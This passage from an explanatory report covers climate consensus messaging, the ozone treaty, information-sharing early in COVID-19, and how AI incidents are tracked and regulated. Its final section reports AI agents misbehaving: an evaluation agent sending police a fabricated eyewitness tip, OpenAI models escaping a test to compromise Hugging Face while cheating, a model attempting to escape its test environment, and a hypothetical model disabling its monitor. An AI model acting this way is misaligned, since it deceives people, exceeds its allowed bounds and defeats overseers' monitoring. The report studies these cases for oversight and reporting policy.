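Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested this on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Before seeing any message, participants guessed on average that 85% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. One group then read that 97% agree, a second read both this and that 88% of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis, and a control group read neither message. The table shows how the first group differed from the control group afterwards.

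| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 |
| Belief that people are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

A difference of 0.47 means that a random person who read the message would give a higher estimate than a random person who did not about 63% of the time. For a difference of 0.06, the figure is about 52%, where 50% would mean no effect. There was moderate evidence that the message affected worry, and the evidence on support for action leaned slightly towards no effect. Adding the 88% figure did not increase belief, worry or support.

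People with little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates of scientific agreement more than others did, mainly because they started further from the truth. That is encouraging, but accepting that scientists agree is easier than accepting that they are right. Someone who thinks climate science is a conspiracy can believe the 97% figure and take it as evidence that the conspiracy is large.

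The researchers recruited participants largely through social media, and 68% of those recruited had a university degree, so the samples do not represent their countries. Lebanon's sample had nine people. Participants also saw the message only once. Still, two earlier meta-analyses, which pooled many experiments, found similarly small effects on belief and worry. One, which also covered other kinds of message, found no effect on support for policy.

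Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a larger test in 2024, comparing 11 interventions, including a consensus message, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, but only by 2.6 percentage points.

### The ozone treaty came before the proof

The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were drifting up into the stratosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there, and the chlorine they released would destroy ozone.

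| Year | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis (1974); the US bans most CFC sprays (1978) | A US scientific panel estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C (1979) |
| 1985 | British scientists report a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole" | Scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, warn of unprecedented warming in the next century |
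| 1987 | 24 countries and the European Community sign the Montreal Protocol | Governments have not yet begun treaty talks |
| 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports losses well beyond Antarctica | Governments join the new IPCC |
| 1990 | Treaty members agree to end CFC production, with 2000 as the deadline for rich countries | The first IPCC report expects unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect to take a decade or more |
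| 1992 | They bring that deadline forward to 1996 | States sign a framework convention without binding cuts |
| 1997 | Rich countries have ended almost all CFC production | States agree on the Kyoto Protocol, which the US never ratifies |
| 2021 | Every UN member state has belonged to the treaty since 2009 | The IPCC calls human influence on warming unequivocal, and emissions are still near their peak |

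The states that signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 committed to halving their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Scientists had good evidence that CFCs were building up in the atmosphere and that chlorine could destroy ozone, but they disagreed about how much ozone the world would lose. The US National Academy of Sciences had estimated the eventual loss at about 16% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984, so the danger had seemed to be shrinking.

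The negotiators also did not know what had caused the ozone hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine, and others blamed air currents or the solar cycle. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that they had left the hole out of their discussions for this reason, though it is hard to believe that the news had no effect on them. Researchers flew aircraft from Chile into the hole that August and September and found that ozone fell where reactive chlorine rose. They announced this result two weeks after the signing.

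But the negotiators did have a source of information they trusted. About 150 scientists from 11 countries had written a joint assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which set out what was known and what was not. States therefore had a common account of the uncertainty when they signed, even though they had no proof of harm.

Better evidence then influenced DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it had promised to stop making them if credible science showed that they endangered health. In early March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, which included a DuPont scientist, reported that ozone had fallen over the populated middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

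### Rival explanations of the treaty's success

DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its mind. The treaty had already limited the market for CFCs, and the company could hope to sell the substitutes. Many people explain the whole agreement in similar terms, saying that states gave up little because cheap substitutes existed.

The expectation of an ozone treaty helped create the CFC substitutes that made the treaty cheap. Companies could easily replace CFCs in spray cans, but in 1987 they had no commercial substitute ready for many refrigerators and air conditioners. DuPont had largely stopped looking for one in the early 1980s, when it expected no new rules, and started again in 1986 as regulation became likely. Greenhouse gases come from far more activities, and no comparable set of replacements was within reach in the 1990s.

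It also helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. Governments could restrict a small number of factories instead of the daily habits of billions of people, and the main producers could keep track of one another's plans. Frontier AI also has only a handful of leading developers, so in this respect it looks more like CFCs than fossil fuels.

The treaty's trade measures, which Barrett and Dannenberg cited as a model of enforcement, dealt with countries' fear of acting alone. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later certain products containing them. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more customers. The treaty also took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to make the cuts while most of its competitors did nothing.

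These measures were not enough for China and India, which wanted help with the cost of switching. In 1990 the members created a fund worth $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if those two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The United States may not have needed reassurance about other countries. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Sunstein compared estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits for the country. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the CFC cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of well over $1 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer, even if no other country took part. For Kyoto, he used an estimate of $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. Such figures depend heavily on how economists value future lives and damage, but the gap between the two treaties is so large that it could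 explain most of the difference in American behaviour.

In terms of the game between Alder and Birch, the United States did better by cutting CFCs whatever the others did, so it could act without knowing what they believed. But it had to know about skin cancer and ozone chemistry, because without that science the agency would have calculated the benefits as zero. The economic explanation therefore holds only if the government had a channel it trusted for that science.

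### Necessary, sufficient or neither

The climate dispute is strong evidence that a trusted source of information is not enough for coordination. Governments that resist cutting their emissions have approved the IPCC's summaries line by line, yet global emissions have risen since its first report. Many voters, especially in the United States, did not accept the reports. This weakens the evidence, but probably not by much, because the consensus experiments suggest that convincing those voters of the facts would add little to their support for action.

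Ozone is weaker evidence on whether a trusted channel is necessary. It rules out the idea that states need consensus on the size of a danger, or proof that the harm has begun, before they will act together. It does not refute the strong version of the claim, because *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* was a trusted channel by any reasonable definition. Nor could organised doubt have been fatal to coordination everywhere, since CFC producers disputed the science for years before the treaty. (Singer's best-known attack on ozone scientists, which accused them of chasing prestige and grants, came in 1989, too late to affect the signing.)

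The Montreal Protocol fits the conditional version best. Its first cuts were flat percentages with fixed dates and did not depend on measurements of the ozone layer. It also required members to review the cuts at least every four years, starting in 1990, in light of new scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. By the first review, they had the Trends Panel's results and a better idea of what substitutes would cost, and they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out.

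## What the COVID-19 pandemic shows about fast-moving evidence

Governments had more than a decade to argue about CFCs, but they may have only a few weeks at the start of a pandemic, when one government usually holds most of the evidence. COVID-19 is a useful test because states had agreed in advance how to share that evidence.

### How a warning should travel

The agreement is the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, administers them. Under WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), the version in force when the pandemic began, a warning went through these steps.

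1. Local health workers report unusual illness or deaths to their national government, which has 48 hours to assess an urgent event.
2. The government considers whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two of these apply, it must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment and keep sending details, such as laboratory results and numbers of cases.
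3. WHO may also use unofficial reports, for example from journalists or other governments. Before acting on one, it must ask the government concerned to verify it, and that government has 24 hours to reply.
4. If the government refuses WHO's help in assessing the event, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough.
5. WHO's director-general consults a committee of experts and decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, which in 2020 was the loudest alarm available.

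WHO relies heavily on unofficial reports. In an average month, it scans 60,000 pieces of information, finds 1,000 relevant signals and identifies 35 new events (WHO, 2023).

The rules leave room for delay. The 24-hour limit starts when a government finishes its assessment, so a government that assesses slowly can report late without breaking the rule. WHO also generally may not share a government's reports with other states until it declares an emergency or confirms that the disease has spread abroad. This presumably makes governments more willing to report, but it may leave other states without a warning in the meantime.

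### Where information stopped in the first weeks

The table combines the chronology in *COVID-19* (2021) with an Associated Press investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). WHO's member states had requested the first, a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response.

| Date | Evidence that somebody had | What officials did |
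|---|---|---|
| Late December 2019 | Three members of a Wuhan family have similar chest scans, but only one had been to the Huanan seafood market. A private laboratory has most of the genome of a SARS-like virus | Wuhan's health commission alerts hospitals on 30 December and publicly reports 27 cases the next day |
| 2–5 January 2020 | Four Chinese laboratories decode the genome | China's National Health Commission forbids laboratories to publish without permission. WHO alerts all governments to the pneumonia cases |
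| 11–13 January | A Shanghai laboratory publishes the genome. Thailand confirms a case in a traveller from Wuhan | Wuhan officials report no evidence that the virus passes between people |
| 20 January | Health workers have caught the virus | Chinese experts confirm on television that it passes between people |
| 30 January | 18 countries outside China have 98 cases | WHO declares an emergency |
| 11 March | 114 countries have 118,000 cases | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |

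The unofficial route worked quickly. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December in three ways, none of them a formal notification from Beijing. Taiwan's disease control agency wrote to ask about press reports, an outbreak-monitoring website posted a translated news story, and WHO's office in China noticed the Wuhan commission's bulletin.

The National Health Commission then held back the genome. Officials later said they had wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and to have four state laboratories check each other's results. Meanwhile, Thai scientists had found a new coronavirus in the traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. The Shanghai laboratory published its sequence without waiting for the authorities, and the government laboratories published theirs a day later.

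Detailed information about patients took at least two weeks longer. In recordings that the Associated Press obtained, WHO's top official in China told colleagues that "they're giving it to us 15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. In public, WHO kept praising China's openness, most likely to get more data. It could not force China to share data, so it had to stay on good terms with the government it was supposed to be checking.

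The Wuhan officials' mid-January statement, recorded in *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*, was also less informative than it sounded, because a lack of evidence for spread between people is reassuring only if someone has looked for it properly. The first definition of a suspected case required pneumonia, so doctors would have missed people with mild symptoms. The family with the similar scans had already given them a reason to worry. The Independent Panel thought WHO should have told countries to assume the virus was spreading between people until the evidence showed otherwise.

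After 30 January, a lack of information is a much weaker excuse for inaction. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" because most governments did little until their own hospitals began to fill. It blamed governments' failure to appreciate the threat and their belief that waiting would do less harm than acting. A minority of countries, some without a confirmed case, prepared at once using the same public information. Many were in East and South-East Asia, where people remembered the SARS epidemic of 2003.

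Fear of acting alone probably doesn't explain the delay. A country that sets up testing and contact tracing protects its own people even if its neighbours do nothing, so it has less reason than Alder or Birch to worry about what others will do. Earlier data from China would have given governments more time, but many wasted the time they had.

### Airborne spread and masks

On 28 March 2020 WHO posted on social media: "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly in droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two. Other scientists suspected that it also travelled in aerosols, much smaller particles that float and can build up in a closed room. The answer mattered because ventilation and good masks protect against aerosols far better than distance and handwashing do.

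The evidence in March did not justify such certainty. Most known infections had happened at close range, which is consistent with spread by either droplets or aerosols, since aerosols are most concentrated near the person breathing them out. A laboratory experiment published that month found that the virus could survive in aerosols for hours, though this didn't prove that people caught it that way. Later reports described a choir rehearsal in Washington State on 10 March, after which 53 of the 61 people present fell ill.

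WHO was slow to change its position on airborne spread. In July 2020, after 239 scientists supported a public appeal, it accepted that it could not rule out aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It listed aerosols as a route of infection in April 2021 and started using the word "airborne" on its website that December. Its chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said as she was leaving in 2022 that WHO should have acted much earlier.

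In late February 2020 the US surgeon general told Americans to stop buying masks, saying that they did not protect the public and that health workers needed them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reversed this advice on 3 April, after better evidence had emerged that people without symptoms could infect others. WHO began advising wider use of fabric masks in June.

A good source of information should change its advice when the evidence changes. But masks were scarce, and WHO had warned in early February that supplies would arrive four to six months late, so officials had a reason to discourage people from buying masks whether or not masks worked. A listener who noticed this could assume that the officials' advice reflected the shortage, and would then have learned little from it about masks.

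It is harder to show how much these mistakes reduced trust. In polls by the health research organisation KFF, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for information about the virus fell from 83% in April 2020 to 67% in September. Trust fell much further among Republicans than among Democrats, though both groups had heard the same reversal on masks, so party politics probably explains much of the decline.

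Experiments give more direct evidence about overconfident messages. In a study published in 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Being open about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing to take it. WHO could have said in March 2020 that close contact seemed to be the main danger, that it was unsure about aerosols, and that opening windows was worthwhile anyway.

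### Who holds the evidence on the virus's origin

WHO was able to correct its advice on aerosols because scientists in many countries could study how the virus spread. But much of the decisive evidence about where the virus came from is in China.

In 2021, WHO set up a group of 27 independent experts to assess the possible origins of the virus. The group published its report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, in June 2025.

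| Possible origin | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Infection from an animal, directly from bats or through another species | Best supported by the available scientific data, but the group could not tell when, where or how it happened |
| Accident in a laboratory or during field research | The group could neither rule it out nor prove it without more information |
| Imported frozen products | No new evidence since the group's 2022 report |
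| Deliberate manipulation, followed by a laboratory accident | No scientific evidence favouring it over natural changes in the virus |

Much of the evidence for an animal origin concerns the Huanan market. About a third of the earliest known patients with usable records had links to it. Early patients also tended to live near the market, including those with no known links to it, though doctors may have looked harder for cases there. Genetic traces showed that traders had sold several kinds of wild animal that might have carried the virus. But nobody has published a thorough investigation of the farms and traders that supplied these animals.

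WHO (2025) said it had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals on sale, and information about research and safety conditions at Wuhan laboratories, but China had shared none of this. The group had also sought laboratory workers' health records and asked the German and US governments for information. It had no original raw data from any source. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) quoted a critic who thought the report added "almost nothing" to independent investigators' work.

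The group also lost the support of some of its own members. Those from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors, as did a fourth member, who resigned two weeks before publication.

China's refusal to release the laboratory records is fairly weak evidence of an accident. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that one happened. She expects the government to withhold the records 95% of the time if there was an accident and 80% of the time if there wasn't, because it controls information tightly anyway. The refusal should then raise her estimate only to 34%. China has also withheld data about market animals, which it would have less reason to do if it were trying to draw attention away from the laboratories.

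The "available scientific data" would probably include more evidence for an animal origin than for a laboratory accident even if the two were equally likely. Researchers can catch bats in Laos and compare published genomes without Beijing's permission, but only the laboratories and the authorities have the laboratory records. The lack of evidence for an accident is therefore less reassuring, though this doesn't make the market evidence wrong.

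### The cost of early dismissals

Some scientists dismissed a laboratory origin long before anyone had this evidence. In February 2020, 27 of them signed a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. One organiser, Peter Daszak, ran a group that had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the journal published a fuller account of his interests only in June 2021. By then a joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts had called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". WHO created the new expert group after a backlash over the mission's limited access and its treatment of the leak theory, according to Al Jazeera's *COVID-19 origin still ‘inconclusive’ after years-long WHO study*.

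The dismissals didn't stop the idea from spreading. In March 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 29% of Americans thought someone had made the virus in a laboratory. In a Politico–Harvard poll in the summer of 2021, 52% thought it had leaked from one. The two questions were different, and the polls can't show that the dismissals caused the change, because political leaders were also promoting the theory and China was visibly withholding data.

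Still, the dismissals gave people a good reason to discount what scientists said next. Researchers who later found evidence for a market origin had to persuade readers who had already heard the same conclusion from people without that evidence. Some of the damage came from well-qualified experts who were overconfident early on, whereas the organised doubt about climate change came mostly from outsiders with an interest in the outcome.

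### Trust and infection rates

In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators published a comparison of 177 countries in *The Lancet*. They estimated how many people in each country caught the virus between January 2020 and September 2021, and adjusted for differences such as seasonal patterns and how many people lived near sea level. They then checked whether the adjusted figures were associated with measures such as preparedness scores, corruption and survey answers about trust.

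Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infection rates. The Independent Panel had already noticed this problem, pointing out that the United States ranked first on one index despite scoring zero for public confidence in government. Countries where more people trusted the government, or each other, tended to have fewer infections. If those associations were causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by 12.9% (uncertainty range 5.7 to 17.8%). Doing the same for trust in other people would have cut them by 40.3% (24.3 to 51.4%).

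The link between trust and lower infection rates may not be causal. Countries with high trust may also have less crowded housing, better sick pay or more competent officials, and the researchers could not adjust for everything. Effective government may also create trust. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained, and the infection figures were estimates from a model because many countries tested few people.

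The survey questions were also about trust in general, so the study doesn't show whether people believed particular health warnings. The larger figure for trust in other people fits the reasoning about Alder and Birch, since people may be more willing to stay at home if they expect their neighbours to. It supports the moderate version of the claim that coordination needs trust, but gives less support to the idea that people need to trust an official information channel.

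### What governments have changed

States agreed to amend the International Health Regulations in June 2024. According to the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), WHO "should" now share information about a serious event with other states if the government concerned refuses help; the earlier wording was "may". Governments "should" also consult WHO in good time about events that are too unclear to require notification. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for the most serious outbreaks.

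These changes would have made only a modest difference in January 2020. The 24-hour limit still begins after the assessment, WHO must still seek verification before acting on unofficial reports, and a government can still refuse an offer of help. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. The United States and a few others rejected them, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries.

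In May 2025, states adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement that deals more directly with samples and genetic data. It needs ratification, and by late 2026 it could not yet take effect because states had not finished its annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. On 13 November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that September's talks were still covering basic matters, such as what a country must do when it detects a pathogen and which databases should hold the sequences.

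The main dispute is over what countries get in return for sharing samples and data. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a proposal from African states under which countries or regions would keep control of their samples and data. Before using these, manufacturers would have to accept a data access agreement and sign a contract to share benefits such as vaccines. Opponents argue that companies may be able to get the sequences elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate replied, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back." A rule that requires countries to share data quickly but offers them nothing in return may fail in the first days of an outbreak, when their cooperation matters most.

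### What carries over to AI

Speed also matters for AI risks. Ten days was a long time in January 2020, and it could be too when an AI agent is copying a working attack from one system to the next. Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents have the same weakness as the health regulations if they start only once a company has decided that something was an incident.

AI developers also hold evidence that nobody else has, as China did. Evaluators who rely on a developer's permission for access may have to choose, as WHO did, between criticising the developer and keeping that access.

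In both fields, scientists, states and companies can suffer for being open. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Beijing health officials closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus as early as 6 January 2020, and barred researchers from working with him. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from the region. An AI developer that reports an incident first may look more dangerous than a rival that kept quiet or never checked for incidents.

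The big difference is that a virus travels. Thai scientists found it in a sick passenger, and by the end of January an Australian laboratory had grown it from a patient's sample. A government can delay such discoveries but can't prevent them for long. Outsiders can't obtain a sample of an unreleased model in this way, even if it has broken into their computers. (A developer that has kept the model can at least rerun the test that went wrong, whereas nobody can rerun the first human infection.)

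The dispute over the virus's origin is therefore a closer comparison for unreleased models than the delay in sharing its genome. Outside scientists could sequence the genome themselves once they had a sample from a patient, but more than six years later they still can't inspect the laboratory records.

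## How AI incidents are recorded and reported

No worldwide agreement requires anyone to report AI incidents, whereas states have promised to tell the WHO about dangerous outbreaks. As a result, most public records of AI incidents start with a news story. The few laws that require AI companies to report incidents are new and mostly cover severe events.

### From a false tip to a database entry

On 18 July 2026, during an evaluation by Anthropic, an AI agent running on the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent Philadelphia police a made-up eyewitness tip about an unsolved homicide. The agent used the tip form on a real website. The site recorded the tip, but police said the resulting email went to spam and never reached investigators. The AI Incident Database's *Police departments* page lists this as Incident 1751.

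The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of harm involving AI. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how a story becomes an entry.

1. Anyone can submit a story, with its address, author, date and full text. Editors call this a report.
2. An editor checks whether the database already has an entry for the event. If it does, the story joins that entry as a further report.
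3. If the event is new, the editor asks whether something specific happened, whether an AI system was involved, whether the system helped to cause the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate.
4. The editor writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, with words such as "reportedly" for claims that nobody has established. The entry takes the date of the event, if known, and not that of the story.
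5. The editor tags the developer, whoever was using the system, whoever suffered or nearly suffered harm, and the systems involved.

Under the guide, an event is a near miss if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. The false tip qualifies because the police's spam filter stopped it. If Claude's own safeguards had blocked the tip, the event would usually not count.

Editors of AI incident databases record what sources allege and don't judge whether it is true. They often have little information about an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), by people who run such databases, recommends ways to handle uncertainty about an incident's cause, severity and technical details.

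### Three trackers

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger list and uses software to sort news reports for it. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Two OpenAI language models then pick out the AI incidents and hazards, and a third writes the titles and summaries.

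A third tracker, from MIT, uses language models to classify the AIID's reports under five sets of categories and adds no events of its own. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes this process and a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers.

| | AIID | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | Incidents (actual harm) and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) | The AIID's incidents |
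| Source | Public documents, such as news stories and court filings | News articles | The AIID's reports |
| Size in late 2026 | About 1,800 incidents in mid-November | About 19,500 incidents and hazards on 1 December | No separate list |
| Updating | Human editors add and revise entries | Language models add entries daily | Language models classify the AIID's reports |

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is over ten times the size of the AI Incident Database (AIID), partly because it includes hazards. Several of its entries for 1 December would not qualify for the AIID.

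| Event | Under the AIID's rules | In the OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A former OpenAI researcher warns that AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values | Excluded as a forecast | Hazard |
| Nvidia and SpaceX announce an AI data center in orbit | Excluded, since nothing has happened yet | Hazard |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 models break into a simulated company network during a British test | Excluded, since the break-in stayed inside a test | Incident, in an entry that also covers real attacks in Canada |
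| Claude sends Philadelphia police a false tip | Incident, as a near miss | Fits the definition of a hazard, since no harm followed |

The monitor also splits single events into several entries. The AIID has one entry for the Hugging Face breach, with 12 reports attached. The OECD monitor has eight entries wholly or partly about it, from *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) on 20 July to *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) on 6 September. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A story that stays in the news can therefore add several events to the count.

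### The argument over "rogue"

The Guardian, Reuters and Wired all wrote that a "rogue" OpenAI agent had attacked Hugging Face, and the OECD's software used the same word in a title, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026). OpenAI used the term "misaligned models". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* collects these stories. Its title uses neither term and describes OpenAI models as having "reportedly compromised" Hugging Face during an evaluation.

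"Rogue" and "misaligned" each suggest a cause. "Rogue" suggests an agent with plans of its own, which is misleading if the critics who blame poor security are right. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes models trying to cheat on a test, so they were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had given them. Someone defending the word could reply that the models still left their permitted bounds and attacked a company unconnected to the test. "Misaligned" describes more exactly the gap between what OpenAI wanted and what the models did, but it can make a failure of containment sound like a purely technical fault.

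The term "incident" was a compromise. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, recalls that "accident" and "failure" would have excluded intentional harm, and that "hazard" did not describe an event.

### Why a rising count is weak evidence of rising danger

The OECD monitor grew from about 14,557 entries in late April 2026 to 19,533 on 1 December, or by about 23 a day. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 new incidents in the AIID from May to July, about 11 a week. The database grew faster between late September and mid-November, adding about 16 a week.

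Some of the new entries are about old events. In September 2026 the AIID added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who was arrested in 2022 after using licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. It added similar cases from California and Florida within weeks. An editor who takes an interest in one kind of misuse will find more of it, so the count will rise even if police officers behave no worse than before.

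Press attention matters even more for a list made from news. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk about the monitor, described the share as stable as the number of incidents rose. This is a reason to doubt that the rising count means rising danger, but it isn't evidence of safety, because events such as a stock market listing can lower the share by adding AI news without anyone using AI more. Attention also moves between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted reports into 14 themes and found that coverage grew for some, shrank for others and was intermittent for the rest.

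The lists also don't measure exposure, meaning how much people use AI. McGregor compares this to counting car crashes without knowing how many miles people drove. If harmful incidents double while AI agents do five times as much work, each task is 60% less likely to cause harm, but the public suffers twice as much harm in total. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough needs the rate of harm per task, while a hospital planning for casualties needs the total. Public lists can't provide the rate, and they provide the total only if they miss few incidents.

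### Estimating what the lists miss

The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose that one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 50 are on both. The first list contains a third of the incidents on the second. If it also contains a third of all incidents, the total is 600:

200 × 150 ÷ 50 = 600

The two lists together contain 300 different incidents, so another 300 would be missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

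The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two lists that rely on the news break this assumption. Suppose 2,000 incidents happened and newspapers covered 600 of them. One list includes 200 of the 600, the other includes 150, and 50 are on both by chance. The estimate is 600, because neither list could have found the other 1,400. It would still be 600 if newspapers had missed 10,000. Famous cases are also more likely than obscure ones to reach both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further.

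Missed matches between the lists have the opposite effect. If the lists describe ten of the shared incidents so differently that nobody recognises them as the same events, the apparent overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 750. Comparing the AIID with MIT's tracker would be useless, because everything on the tracker comes from the AIID, so the formula would imply that the AIID had missed nothing.

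### What the companies held in September 2026

Newspapers miss most of what happens inside AI companies. In the third week of September 2026, the latest entry in the AI Incident Database, which covers all companies and many years, was number 1697 (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents and a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Ten days later, Mills reported tens of thousands of episodes, all from recent months, and her sources thought the total could grow well beyond that.

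These figures count different things. The AIID would exclude most of the episodes, because they had caused no known harm and many occurred only in tests. Mills's sources also noted that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many episodes. If 5% of 400,000 runs went wrong, a company would have 20,000 episodes to review.

AI companies know how many tests they ran, so they can calculate how often a problem occurs, which public incident lists don't allow. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of a set of runs whose tasks were impossible to complete without escaping. Researchers could compare that rate with a later model's on the same test. The rate is a poor guide to how often the model would try to escape in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the runs to elicit escape attempts.

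### Eighty-three days in Philadelphia

The police had the false tip from the first day but little reason to suspect that an AI agent had written it. Anthropic could have found this in its logs but didn't notice at the time. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", so the police probably learned of the AI agent's role in the second half of September. Anthropic told the public on 9 October, 83 days after the event, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

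Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to disclose. Better monitoring could have saved two months, while a faster press office would have saved two or three weeks at most.

The delay also tends to make recent months look safer than they will a year later, when more of their incidents have been recorded. The AIID gives the tip its true date of 18 July, but anyone who counted July's incidents in September would have missed it.

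### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have each written reporting duties for the most capable models.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same developers, from January 2027 |
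| What | "Serious incidents", such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | "Critical safety incidents" | A list close to California's |
| To whom | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
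| How publicly | Confidential | Confidential, with an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | The office publishes an annual report |

The European code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. It gives them two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

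California's definition has four parts. Two cover death or injury caused by a model escaping control or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

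The false tip fits none of these. Haiku models are also Anthropic's smallest, so this one may fall below the law's size threshold. The Hugging Face breach caused no physical injuries, so it would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI's own monitors. The hypothetical model that switched off its monitor for eleven minutes is more likely to qualify, but its developer would first have to decide that switching off the monitor was deceptive and made a catastrophe more likely. Neither public list would include that incident unless it became public.

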